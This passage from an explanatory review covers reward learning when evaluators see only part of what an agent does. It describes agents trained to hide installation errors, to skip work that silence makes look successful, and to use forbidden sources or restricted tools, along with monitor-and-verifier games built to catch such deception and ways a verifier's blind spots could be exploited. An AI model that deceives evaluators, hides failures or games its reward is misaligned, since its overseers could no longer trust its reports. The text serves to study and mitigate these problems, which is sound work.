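| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should log its errors, but training teaches it to hide them. This is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates the agent's work by 1.5 on average. If the evaluator's suspicion were above five in six, training would no longer favour hiding errors. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the trained agent changed its behaviour exactly where their formula predicted.

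More suspicion doesn't always help. In the second case, CUDA will probably fail, so the agent should stop after the driver. But stopping leaves a log that looks like a hidden failure, so the agent tries the installation anyway and logs the result to prove that it hid nothing, which is called overjustification. If the chance of success is between zero and one third, no level of suspicion will get the agent to stop, because stopping always leaves the suspicious log, whereas trying and hiding any error leaves it only when the installation fails.

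Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever training selects a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is. The theorem assumes that a given state always looks the same to the evaluator, that the evaluator chooses as the model describes, and that training uses unlimited comparisons and finds the best policy under the fitted reward.

For any policy, the average overestimate minus the average underestimate equals J_obs − J_U. Training selects a policy with a higher J_obs and a lower J_U than the truly optimal policy, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. The evaluator must therefore overestimate the selected policy more, or underestimate it less, than the optimal one.

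The evaluator's beliefs can be accurate or very wrong, but they must not depend on which policy produced the run. If the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J_U even if they saw nothing, because they could work out the policy's average value. Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic. They also acknowledge that real people don't choose as the model describes, but expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

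### When telling two states apart earns nothing

A partial view can also make the best policy constant. Suppose two states look alike to the evaluator whenever the agent takes the same action in both. The agent's score then depends only on its action, so even an agent with a perfect sensor does best by taking the higher-scoring action in both states.

This invented example applies Lang and colleagues' model to the production line. The machine has a perfect sensor, so it could stop for every fault and at no other time, and so incur none of the intended penalties. These are 10 for a missed fault and 1 for a needless stop. A supervisor scores each moment with these penalties in mind but sees only whether the line is moving. They therefore score each view, moving or stopped, by the average penalty they believe it carries.

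| What the supervisor believes | Score for running | Score for stopping | What the machine learns | Average intended cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults occur 5% of the time, and the machine ignores them | −0.5 | −0.95 | Always run | 0.5 |
| Faults occur 5% of the time, and the machine obeys a 90% accurate sensor | −0.06 | −0.68 | Always run | 0.5 |
| Faults occur 20% of the time, and the machine ignores them | −2 | −0.8 | Always stop | 0.95 |

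The supervisor in the second row trusts the machine, assuming that a running line is almost certainly healthy and that a stopped one has a 32% chance of a fault. Scoring based on these assumptions trains the machine to run through every fault. The machine's sensor is already perfect, so a better one wouldn't help. Changing the penalties wouldn't help either, because no pair of scores for running and stopping gives the machine a reason to stop only for faults.

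The supervisor doesn't need to see everything. Suppose they sometimes notice the ruined goods after a missed fault and give that moment its true score of −10. If the other scores stay the same, the trusting supervisor has to notice only about 6% of missed faults for the machine to score higher by stopping for them. The machine would then stop for faults and run when the line was healthy, which is what the designer wants.

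In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the agent can get credit for work it never does. Its task is to install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. A successful installation has a reward of 5 and leaves no message in the log, while a failed one has a reward of −1 and does leave a message. Skipping the installation has a reward of 0 and also leaves no message. If the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success, it values skipping at 4.5. If an attempt has a 50% chance of success, its true expected reward is 2, but the evaluator values it at only 1.75 on average, so the agent skips the installation.

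Lang and colleagues give a case where training never leads the agent to the best action, however the evaluator chooses. The agent has three actions. The best one and a worse one usually produce outcomes that look identical, but the best one occasionally produces the third action's outcome instead, which looks different. If the evaluator favours the shared appearance, the agent picks the worse action, because it produces that appearance every time. If the evaluator favours the other appearance, the agent picks the third action.

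Automatic evaluators can have a partial view too, such as a program that checks only a model's final answers. Researchers have found that a model that gives the same reply to every request can score well with an automatic judge.

### Rewards computed from single observations

A similar problem arises when the reward depends only on what the agent itself sees at one moment. Suppose a program rates each image from a robot's camera, and the rating is the robot's reward. Even if the program rated every image as a wise person would after long thought, its ratings couldn't account for anything outside the image. A black image might mean that the lights are off, that the lens cap is on or that the building has burned down. Since the same image can come from a good state or a terrible one, no single rating is right for both.

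The designer has to choose ratings based on the behaviour they will produce, which depends on what the robot can do. For example, a designer who wants a robot to gather blue blocks might reward it for the amount of blue in its view. This could work well if the robot can only pick up and move blocks. If it also has a brush and blue paint, it can get more reward by painting the wall in front of its camera and staring at it. From then on its best policy is constant, since it should keep looking at the wall wherever the blocks are. The reward is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell whether it was a good one without knowing whether the robot had paint.

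This problem doesn't arise when the reward can depend on the full state. With a finite number of states and no randomness, there is always a reward for individual states that makes the desired behaviour the only optimal one. When the reward depends on a single image, there may be no such reward, as in the supervisor example, where no pair of scores worked.

One response is to base rewards on more than the current observation. Using the last few images helps only if they contain the missing information. Using the whole history is more promising, and RLHF already lets evaluators compare longer stretches of behaviour. But this doesn't fully solve the problem, because Lang and colleagues' evaluators read the whole log and the agent still learns to hide its errors.

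The designer could instead compute the reward from the agent's own model of the world. A robot that knows the blocks haven't moved would then gain nothing by painting the wall. But the designer has to find the part of the model that represents gathered blocks. An agent that optimises hard enough may also find strange situations that its model wrongly classifies as gathered blocks. Some researchers are optimistic about this last problem, partly because image classifiers now make fewer mistakes on inputs designed to fool them.

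A more basic objection is that an agent doesn't necessarily adopt its reward as a goal. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, so a robot that never tries the paint may never learn to use it. The argument therefore shows which policy would be best under a reward, but not which policy training will produce.

### Allowing for the evaluator's beliefs

If the evaluator's partial view causes the trouble, the designer could take it into account when fitting the reward. The program would then look for true values G that, combined with the evaluator's beliefs, explain the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues show that this can work, but that even unlimited comparisons may leave several answers. Adding any G′ to the true values leaves every choice unchanged if

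Σ B(h | v) G′(h) = 0 for every view v

The evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of runs that look alike. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The program could therefore assign a very high value to success with suppressed errors and a correspondingly low value to success with ordinary logging. These values would fit the evaluator's choices perfectly and teach the agent to suppress errors. In the NumPy example, the evaluator's choices are enough to determine the true values.

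Lang and colleagues tested the method with simulated evaluators in four settings, two with CUDA and two with NumPy. Standard training produced the wrong policy in all four. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs produced the right policy in three, but in the first CUDA case above, the agent still hid its errors. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the evaluator's choices didn't determine the true values in either CUDA case.

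This method wouldn't solve the problem on the invented production line. Even if the designer knew the trusting supervisor's beliefs exactly, they could learn from the supervisor's choices only that running looks better than stopping by about 0.62. The intended costs would produce this difference, but so would a penalty of 0.62 for every stop and none for running through a fault, which would make always running the right policy.

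The designer also has to know what the evaluator believes, which can differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that when the choices do determine the true values, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the fitted values. They also suggest modelling only what the evaluator expects about the features that affect the reward, because people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complicated system. Another option is to combine many partial evaluations, which take little effort, with a few complete ones. The evaluator could also question the agent, but this works only if the evaluator can get truthful answers and understand them.

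### A monitor that reads the whole record

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, take a different approach, in which the designer doesn't need to know the evaluator's beliefs. They treat evaluation as a game between an agent and a monitor. The agent does a task and earns a reward based on what the evaluator sees. The monitor reads the full record of the agent's work, then either describes a deception or reports that it found none. A verifier, which doesn't change during training, checks the monitor's claim and gives it a score V:

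- c for correctly exposing a deception
- 0 for correctly reporting that there was none
- −c for anything else, such as a false accusation or a missed deception

The monitor tries to maximise V, while the agent tries to maximise its reward minus λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the experiments, the penalty was never negative, so the agent gained nothing from the monitor's mistakes.

Li and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which the monitor makes the best possible claim about every record and the agent does as well as it can against that monitor. They prove that neither the agent nor the monitor deceives anyone in any such equilibrium if the verifier is perfect, some truly optimal policy is honest, and the expected penalty for any dishonest policy exceeds the extra overestimation it gains over the honest one.

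In the first CUDA case, the agent hides a failure in half of its runs, and the evaluator overestimates its work by 1.5 on average. If c is 1, the expected penalty is λ/2, so the theorem requires λ to be above 3. But any λ above 2 is enough, because hiding errors raises the agent's apparent value only from 3.5 to 4.5. The theorem's bound is higher because it leaves out the 0.5 of true value that the agent loses by doing so.

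With an imperfect verifier, the result still holds if the error in the verifier's expected score for any claim is less than c/2 and the penalty meets a stricter condition. The correct claim about a record should score at least c more than any incorrect one. Errors smaller than c/2 on both scores can narrow this gap but can't reverse the order.

In practice, Li and colleagues use language models for all three roles. The monitor has to name the suspicious behaviour, quote evidence for it and explain how that evidence supports the accusation. A program checks that the quotations appear in the record, and the verifier then judges whether the explanation follows from them. During training, the monitor learns faster than the agent so it can keep up with new forms of deception.

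They tested this on three tasks. In the first, the agent plays a professional who has made a mistake or is pursuing a hidden goal, and a user asks about it. In the second, it answers factual questions and could use a forbidden source that contains the answers. In the third, it shops online and could use restricted tools that make the task easier. The table compares agents trained only to do the task against agents that also had a monitor.

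| Agent | Training | Deceptive role-play replies | Correct answers without the forbidden source | Successful purchases without restricted tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Task reward only | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Monitor that doesn't learn | 60% | 21% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Monitor that learns | 6% | 38% | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | Task reward only | 77% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Monitor that doesn't learn | 22% | 0% | 14% |
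| Qwen3-4B | Monitor that learns | 9% | 47% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | Task reward only | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Monitor that doesn't learn | 97% | 38% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | Monitor that learns | 7% | 47% | 86% |

These are large improvements, and in the last two tasks the agents with a learning monitor almost never used the forbidden source or restricted tools. A smaller monitor, with 3 billion parameters, worked about as well on the 8-billion-parameter agent. All the agents were small by 2026 standards, so the results may not hold for much more capable ones. The role-play figures also depend on another language model's judgement of what counts as deceptive, though that model agreed with human annotators on 93% of 480 samples.

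The theorem offers limited reassurance about the verifier, because it requires the error to be below c/2 for every possible claim, and the measured error rates are averages. Depending on which model served as the verifier, it rejected between 9% and 24% of valid accusations and accepted between 1% and 7% of false ones. Li and colleagues convert these rates into errors of between 0.18c and 0.485c, all below the limit. But a verifier that is usually right could still be consistently wrong about one kind of deception, and an agent under training has an incentive to find that kind.

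The method also requires a complete record for the monitor to read, which on the production line would have to include the sensor's readings as well as the machine's actions. Even then, a monitor that checked only for deception might find nothing wrong with a machine that openly kept running through every fault. To catch this degenerate policy, it would have to check for readings that should have changed the machine's behaviour but didn't.

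### When hiding information helps

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* proves that hiding information is sometimes part of the best joint policy for a person and an assistant who want the same thing. A designer who penalises an agent whenever it hides anything from a person may therefore penalise part of the best policy.

In one example, a person asks for a list of the available CUDA versions and picks one to install. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software, but can communicate only by removing versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. If four versions are available and only one is compatible, a person choosing at random from the full list would be right 25% of the time, but would always be right with the shortened list. This works even if the person doesn't know that the assistant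 changed the list.

In this example, the assistant hides versions only because it can't tell the person what it knows. The paper proves that if the assistant can send unlimited messages without penalty, or knows nothing that the person doesn't, there is always an optimal joint policy in which it hides nothing. In another example from the paper, the assistant's best policy is to turn error logging back on, because the person needs to know whether an installation worked before running an experiment. By contrast, the agent in Lang and colleagues' example hides errors because its reward depends on the person's opinion of its work, not on what the person can then do.

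The assistant has another reason to hide information when the person makes mistakes, even if the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't. Suppose the person chooses between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary shows only which setting is better. The person is more likely to choose wrongly when the difference in value seems small. Under the paper's formula for such mistakes, the person earns about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant should provide the summary.

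To distinguish this kind of help from deception, the paper considers the assistant's whole policy. Removing a single version from the list leaves the person with less information, but if the person knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions, the shortened list shows which ones are compatible, which the full list doesn't. The paper proves that there is always an optimal joint policy in which the assistant's behaviour as a whole doesn't withhold information in this sense. This result assumes that the person also acts optimally, and it doesn't hold for people who make mistakes like those in the manual example.

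## Training image-reading models on correct answers alone

A program that checks only a model's final answer gives a correct answer the same score whether the model studied the accompanying picture or ignored it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such programs to decide which answers to reward. Developers who apply RLVR to vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, usually hope that the models will get better at reading images.

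Suppose the correct answer to a geometry question is 12, and the wording alone makes 12 the most likely answer. A model that works out 12 from the diagram earns the same reward as one that guesses it from the wording, so training reinforces both strategies. If guessing works nearly as often as looking, using the image earns little extra reward, although the designer may care a lot about whether the model uses it.

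A common training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. With that division, if two answers out of five are correct, each correct one gets about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. A correct answer gets the same +1.22 whether the model guessed it from the text or read the diagram carefully.

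Guessing from the text alone can work surprisingly often. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, tested Google's Gemma-3 on open-ended questions from ViRL39K, a public set of training questions with images. The model answered 43% correctly with the images and 31% without them.

### Training with the images removed

To find out how much a model can learn without images, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems from the Geometry3K dataset. Some runs used the real diagrams, and others replaced them with blank grey canvases, written descriptions or nothing. Training changed only the language model, not the vision encoder that turns images into its input.

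Each condition had three runs of 100 steps, followed by a test on 601 new problems. Before training, the model answered 17.5% of these problems correctly with the diagrams and 6.8% without them. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| What came with each training question | Gain when tested with diagrams | Share of the real-image gain | Gain when tested without diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
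| Real diagram | 23.8 | 100% | 3.6 |
| Written description of the diagram | 17.1 | 72% | 3.7 |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 57% | 4.4 |
| Grey canvas | 12.5 | 52% | 3.2 |

With a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, training on grey canvases recovered even more of the gain from training on real diagrams: 78%. The model answered 141 questions correctly before training, 257 after training on grey canvases, and 290 after training on real diagrams. The 78% figure comes from one run per condition, and its 95% interval of 64% to 92% accounts for the choice of test questions but not for differences between runs.

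The models seem to have learned more than how to present their answers properly. Before training, the 3B model already gave an answer that the checker could extract on 497 of the 601 problems, and on those problems alone, blind training still recovered just over half of the gain from training with real images.

These results show how much a model can gain without images, but not how much of the real-image model's gain came from text. A model that trains with diagrams might learn to read them and never need the strategies that a blind model picks up. Even so, a designer can't take the rise in accuracy from 17.5% to 41.3% as proof that the model learned to read diagrams, because over half of that rise was possible without them.

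### Blind-trained models still use images

None of these models follows a constant policy. Those trained on grey canvases correctly answer about 30% of the test problems with the diagrams and 10% without them. A machine that keeps the production line running through every alarm does follow a constant policy, so it would perform equally well with its sensor unplugged.

Before this training, the model could already read diagrams to some extent, and practice on the text may have improved the reasoning it applies to what it reads. Training without images tests only whether the model needed them to learn, so a gain from it is no evidence that the final policy ignores its input. Removing the images at test time shows whether the model needs them to answer.

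### Better scores and worse eyesight

A geometry score combines many skills, so Ye and colleagues also tested how well the models read coordinate plots. In one kind of question, an arrow marks a point and the model reads its coordinate. In another, the model is given a point's name, such as K8, and has to find the point. In a third, which they call discovery, the model is given only a relation, such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate".

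For the marked and named points, the test paired images that had the same question but different answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so a model that gave the same answer to both scored zero.

Training the 3B model on geometry problems with real diagrams improved its reading of marked points by 14.3 percentage points, and training it with grey canvases instead improved it by 13.8. Its score on finding named points rose by only 1.8 points with real diagrams, which could be chance, and fell by 2.8 with grey canvases. The 7B model did learn something from the diagrams, since its score on named points rose by 3.5 points with real diagrams and by only 1.2 with grey canvases, but this effect is small compared with its 25-point gain on the geometry problems.

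Longer training made the 3B model worse at finding named points. In two runs of 400 steps, Ye and colleagues used real diagrams throughout and also trained the vision encoder.

| Training steps | Geometry problems correct, in each run | Pairs of named points correct, in each run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1%, 42.8% | 47.7%, 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3%, 49.6% | 45.0%, 44.7% |
| 400 | 43.6%, 45.3% | 40.7%, 41.3% |

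By the end, both runs were far better than the untrained model at geometry problems and worse at finding named points. In one run, the geometry score rose by only three correct answers between steps 100 and 400, although 137 of the 601 answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

It isn't clear what caused the loss. The long runs differed from the earlier ones in length, problem selection, reward and whether the vision encoder could change, and the experiment didn't test these differences separately.

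The shorter grey-canvas runs offer a clue to how such losses can happen. Each of the three runs lost between 45 and 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and all three lost the same 39 pairs. In those 39 pairs, there were 40 images that the models from all three runs answered wrongly, and for 39 of these images they gave the same wrong answer. The most common mistake was to answer 1 when the correct answer was −1.

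A lost minus sign would explain 15 of the 39 shared errors. The models may drop the sign because the answers to geometry problems are usually lengths and angles, which are positive. The grey-canvas models can't have learned the shared errors from training images. At least one of the models trained on real diagrams made the same mistake in 29 of the 39 cases.

### Questions that need the picture

Ye and colleagues argue that the remedy is to change the questions. They propose a design rule called visual resolvability. The model must need the image to answer a question correctly, and with the image it must sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. The second requirement matters because GRPO gives every answer in a group an adjusted score of zero when the answers are all right or all wrong.

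A program draws labelled points on a coordinate plot and asks about one of them without naming it. In one example, the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, which is K8 at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In a second version of the plot, K8 is at (6, −1). The question is the same and K8 is still the lowest point, but the answer is now 6. Other pairs of plots change which point is lowest, or change something irrelevant so that the answer should stay the same.

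The training set had 2,880 questions on plots with 8 or 12 points. Half asked for a coordinate, and the other half asked only which point fitted the description. Before training, Ye and colleagues had the 7B model try each question 16 times with the image and 16 times without. Without images, only 133 of 46,080 answers were correct. At that rate, at most about 1.4% of groups of five answers would contain a correct one, so a model answering without images would have almost nothing to learn from. For 93% of the questions, the model did better with the image than without it, and the question was neither too easy nor too hard for it when it had the image.

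They then trained the model with ordinary GRPO. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for the right format, with nothing extra for looking at the image. On new plots with 20 points, more than in any training plot, accuracy at discovery rose from 42.5% to 74% after 30 training steps and 87.5% after 100.

Replacing the test images with grey canvases reduced accuracy to exactly zero. This confirms that the model needs the images, but accuracy fell all the way to zero partly because both the trained and untrained models always answered 0 when given a grey canvas, and 0 was never a possible coordinate.

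The comparison with blind training, in which grey canvases replaced the images, is more informative. After 30 steps on grey canvases, the model scored 38.5% on real images, slightly below where it started. Over four pairs of runs, training on real images beat training on grey canvases by an average of 35 percentage points. Nearly all of the grey-canvas model's reward came from format, and only about 3% of its training answers were correct at step 30.

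The improvement carried over to a test of named points that Ye and colleagues had built before the training set, where the score rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. But scores on tables and on plots in another style changed by at most about 5 percentage points. Coordinate plots are also convenient because a program can generate them and guarantee that the answer can't be inferred from the text. For photographs, a designer would first have to measure how often the model can answer without the image.

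The training reward was a poor guide to progress. It was above 97% of its maximum by step 13, but the model kept getting better at finding points on the denser plots until step 75. A designer who stopped training when the reward levelled off would have missed much of the improvement.

### Adding a description that gives the answer away

In another experiment, the model trained on the same images and questions, but each prompt also included a written description of the plot. A larger model had generated the descriptions without being given the questions. From the description alone, the untrained 7B model could answer between 41% and 58% of similar questions on plots with 8 or 12 points.

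After 30 steps, this model got at least 97% of its training questions right, about the same as one trained without descriptions. But when Ye and colleagues tested both on the 20-point plots with only the images, discovery had improved by 12 points for the model trained with descriptions and 32 points for the other. Giving the first model descriptions during the test as well raised its accuracy to 65.5% at most.

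The image stayed in the prompt, and the designer's objective didn't change. But the description gave the model another way to earn the reward, so using the image added less reward than before.

Mixing the new questions with ordinary ones had the opposite effect. Ye and colleagues trained the 7B model for 30 steps on various mixtures of coordinate plots and ViRL39K questions, with one run per mixture.

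| Share of coordinate plots in training | Change in discovery on 20-point plots, in percentage points | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 50.9% |
| None | −1.0 | 54.8% |
| One third | +27.5 | 51.9% |
| All | +33.0 | 41.9% |

Training on a mixture with one third coordinate plots gave most of the improvement in discovery and kept the model's accuracy on ordinary questions, but missed most of the accuracy gain that ordinary training would have brought. Training only on coordinate plots made the model clearly worse at ordinary questions.

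### Physics problems with black images

In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that training without images could work better than training with them. They built a test from 1,000 physics problems, each in four versions. Level 1 is entirely text. Level 2 moves the structure of the system, such as the layout of a circuit, into a diagram, and Level 3 moves the labels and quantities there too. Level 4 puts everything into one image, including the handwritten question.

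The physics is the same at every level, but the 15 models tested averaged 49.2% at Level 1 and 35.8% at Level 4. The largest drop, 7.4 points, came when the labels and quantities moved into the diagram. A group of 100 high-school students scored 54% at Level 1 and 56% at Level 4 on a smaller set of the problems.

To see whether training would close this gap, they trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 8,000 other physics problems that GPT-5-mini had judged to require their images. They used an algorithm related to GRPO. In one condition, they replaced every training image with a black one, but all the tests used normal images.

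| Model | Level 1 | Level 4 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 |
| Trained with real images | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 |
| Trained with black images | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 |

Training with black images gave larger gains than training with real ones at both levels. The gap between Level 1 and Level 4 widened in both conditions, and Xiang and colleagues conclude that the models improved at general physics skills, such as choosing laws and manipulating equations, but not at reading diagrams. That seems right. The Level 4 score was 65% of the Level 1 score before training, 59% after training with real images and 62% after training with black ones, so most of the widening comes from higher scores overall and doesn't mean that the models got worse at reading diagrams.

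Level 4 also provides more evidence that blind-trained models use images. A model that ignored the image there wouldn't know what the question was.

Results on other tests were mixed. Black images often gave much, and sometimes all, of the gain in mathematics, while real images were clearly better for the 4B model on two of the physics tests. These comparisons use each run's best score during training, which inflates the gains and makes small differences between conditions hard to interpret.

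A model can learn from problems it can't solve because a large set of them has patterns that can't be seen in any single problem. Multiple-choice options narrow down the answer, and problems with similar wording often use similar formulas. Xiang and colleagues checked this by deleting text from the training questions as well as blacking out the images. The 4B model's best gain on MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams, was about 27 points with a quarter of the text deleted and close to zero with all of it deleted.

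Learning the answer format explained only part of the effect. After a 7B model had nearly mastered the format, training on black images raised its score on one mathematics test by another 19 points, compared with 21 for real images. On MathVerse, the gains were 4 points with black images and 10 with real ones.

The physics results differ from those of Ye and colleagues, whose blind model learned nothing from training on coordinate-plot questions. One likely reason is that the two groups used different methods to decide whether a question needed its image. GPT-5-mini's judgement about a problem doesn't show what a model could learn from thousands of similar ones, whereas repeated attempts without images at least measure how often a blind model would earn a reward at the start of training.

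### Removing the images only at the test

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, trained models with normal images and removed the images afterwards. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL39K with GRPO and with a variant called DAPO, then tested it on six problem sets, mostly in mathematics. Before training, the model averaged 43.0% with images.

| Training algorithm | Tested with original images | Tested with black or white images | Tested with text only |
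|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| DAPO | 55.8% | 55.4% | 56.3% |

If these figures are right, the trained models hardly use images, and the DAPO model does slightly better without them. Gao and colleagues conclude that training turns such models into "blind reasoners" that rely on language patterns. This claim is much stronger than one about gains from blind training because it concerns what the final policy does.

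However, this result is hard to reconcile with the others. Both groups started from the same 7B model and tested it on Geometry3K. After training with real diagrams, Ye and colleagues' model's score fell from 48.3% to 12.5% when grey canvases replaced the test diagrams. The score of Gao and colleagues' GRPO model fell only from 40.2% to 37.8% with blank images. Different training questions, prompts or ways of marking answers might explain some of the difference, but it is very large.

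One published example also raises doubts. The question asks how many items in a bar chart sold fewer than five units in at least one store. Given a blank image, the DAPO model still listed the items, with sales of 6 and 3 for one and 9 and 5 for another. Gao and colleagues call these numbers hallucinated, but they match what the model read from the real chart.

No model could work out those numbers from the question as printed. The model may have memorised the chart from earlier training, or the image may have reached it by mistake. Another language model shortened the responses for publication and may have introduced the numbers. Memorising test questions would also be a problem, but a different one from learning to guess from wording.

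Until someone explains the discrepancy, the figures from Ye and colleagues seem more reliable, partly because that group has published the individual test answers behind them. Both groups agree that rewarding correct answers doesn't by itself make a model learn from images.

### Paying the model to look

Instead of changing the questions, a designer can add a reward for using the image. Gao and colleagues do this by showing the model three versions of each training image: the original, one with random patches hidden, and one with added noise. The model gets a bonus if hiding patches changes the probabilities of the words it writes, and a penalty if noise changes them. Another penalty for uncertainty keeps its output from becoming nearly random.

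Across ten sets of mathematical and medical problems, this raised the 7B model's average from 65.4% with ordinary GRPO to 69.7%. An earlier method, PAPO, reached 67.2% in the same comparison. The bonus alone gave 68.1% and the noise penalty alone 67.0%, so both seem to help.

The designer still has to know something about the images. Hiding 60% of the patches worked best for mathematics, but 20% was better for medical images, probably because a small lesion is easy to cover up.

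The bonus rewards any change in the output, whether or not it improves the answer, so a model could get some of it just by wording its reasoning differently when patches are missing. The higher accuracy suggests that the models did more than this, but accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to images. Measuring how much of the extra gain came from using the images would require a matched run without them.

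*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model for describing the image well. The model first writes a description, then its reasoning and an answer. In a second pass, it tries to answer the same question from the description alone. It earns one reward if the first answer is correct and another if the second one is. GRPO handles the two rewards separately, so that success on one doesn't hide failure on the other.

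They compared this with a reward for correct answers alone, using the same 47,000 training questions. The average over seven tests rose from 50.7% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 47.1% to 48.8% for the 3B version. MiMo-VL-7B improved more, from 46.0% to 49.5%. Training took about a quarter longer in the example they give.

They also measured the language shortcut rate, which is how often a model gave the right answer after writing a description that wasn't enough to support it. They report that the new reward lowered this rate from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7B model. But the figures for the seven tests average about 8.7% both with and without the reward, so there is no clear improvement. For the 3B model, they average 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without.

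This may be because the reward for descriptions still allows the original shortcut. If the model can answer a question from the question's text alone, it can do so again in the second pass, so even an empty description earns the reward. The model also receives the question before it writes the description, so it could include a guessed answer.

An empty description would earn nothing on a question that needs its image. But Ye and colleagues got large improvements on such questions using the ordinary reward for correct answers and format.

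## Reasoning that stops depending on the input

An agent can also drift towards ignoring its input even when the reward favours using it. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe this in *RAGEN-2*, which studies language-model agents that act over several turns. At each turn, the agent receives an observation, writes out its reasoning and acts. As training went on, the reasoning still varied between attempts but depended less and less on the problem the agent was given. They call this template collapse.

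The production-line machine with the wrong penalties keeps running when its alarms sound because obeying them would reduce its reward. But the agents in *RAGEN-2* could have earned more reward by responding to their inputs, so the explanation must be in how training works.

### Variety within inputs and between them

Let X be the input, meaning everything the agent has in front of it when it starts to reason, and let Z be the reasoning it writes. A standard identity from information theory splits the variety of the reasoning into two parts:

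H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning Z over all inputs, which measures its total variety. H(Z | X) is the variety that remains when the input X is fixed, which you can see when the agent tries the same problem repeatedly. I(X; Z) is the mutual information, which measures how much you can infer about the input from the reasoning it produced.

Suppose a puzzle has four equally likely starting positions, each with two sentences of reasoning of its own, and the agent picks one of the two at random. All eight sentences are equally common, so H(Z) is 3 bits. Once the position is known, only the choice between two sentences remains, so H(Z | X) is 1 bit, and the other 2 bits identify the position.

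Now suppose the agent picks from all eight sentences at random, whatever the position. H(Z) is still 3 bits, but all of it now comes from variation within each input, and the reasoning is independent of the position. The agent's reasoning would vary more than before across repeated runs of the same puzzle.

Wang and colleagues distinguish four regimes, which the same puzzle can illustrate.

| Regime | How the agent picks its sentence | H(Z \| X) | I(X; Z) | H(Z) |
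|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | From two that belong to the position | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Template collapse | From all eight, whatever the position | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Compressed reasoning | Always the one that belongs to the position | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Low-entropy collapse | Always the same one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Developers often monitor entropy within inputs to check that training is healthy. In this example, it is highest in template collapse and zero in compressed reasoning, where the agent may simply have become confident about what to do.

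Template collapse doesn't necessarily make the policy constant. A language model can still use the input when it writes its action, so its actions may depend on the input even if its reasoning doesn't. If the input could affect the action only through the reasoning, the actions would be constant too.

### What the designer would have seen

Wang and colleagues mostly trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, for up to 400 steps. Their four main tasks were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; FrozenLake, which involves crossing a slippery grid without falling into holes; mathematics problems; and Countdown, which involves finding a calculation that reaches a target number. They also used web search, online shopping and programming tasks. In the standard set-up, the agent made 16 attempts at each of 8 prompts per step.

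They estimated mutual information by testing whether the model could match a piece of reasoning to the prompt that produced it. Without their remedy, this estimate fell well before the success rate did, while entropy within inputs stayed high. At that stage, a designer who tracked reward and output variety would have found nothing wrong. Checking the format wouldn't have helped either, because some runs produced almost perfectly formatted output that depended little on the input.

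The problem did eventually show up in the reward. In one ordinary Sokoban run, the success rate fell below 1%. When that run was at its best, the model could still match 54% of its reasoning to the right prompt out of eight, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so its reasoning was still far from independent of the input.

Across runs with different settings, the best estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information is therefore the better indicator, but its correlation with success is moderate and doesn't show that losing input dependence causes failure.

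Wang and colleagues also treat shorter reasoning as a sign of template collapse, because reasoning became shorter in all eight experiments they checked. But one of these was a Sokoban run that used their remedy. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports a similar drop after about 70 training steps, but attributes it to the model improving faster without reasoning than with it. Reasoning can also disappear altogether. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning can make reasoning models stop writing complete reasoning, and that final-answer scores largely fail to reveal this.

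### How similar rewards weaken the update

The proposed cause starts with the way training compares attempts at the same prompt. If R is the reward for an attempt z and b(x) is the average reward for prompt x, the part of the update that comes from the task is

g_task(x) = E[ (R − b(x)) ∇ log π(z | x) ]

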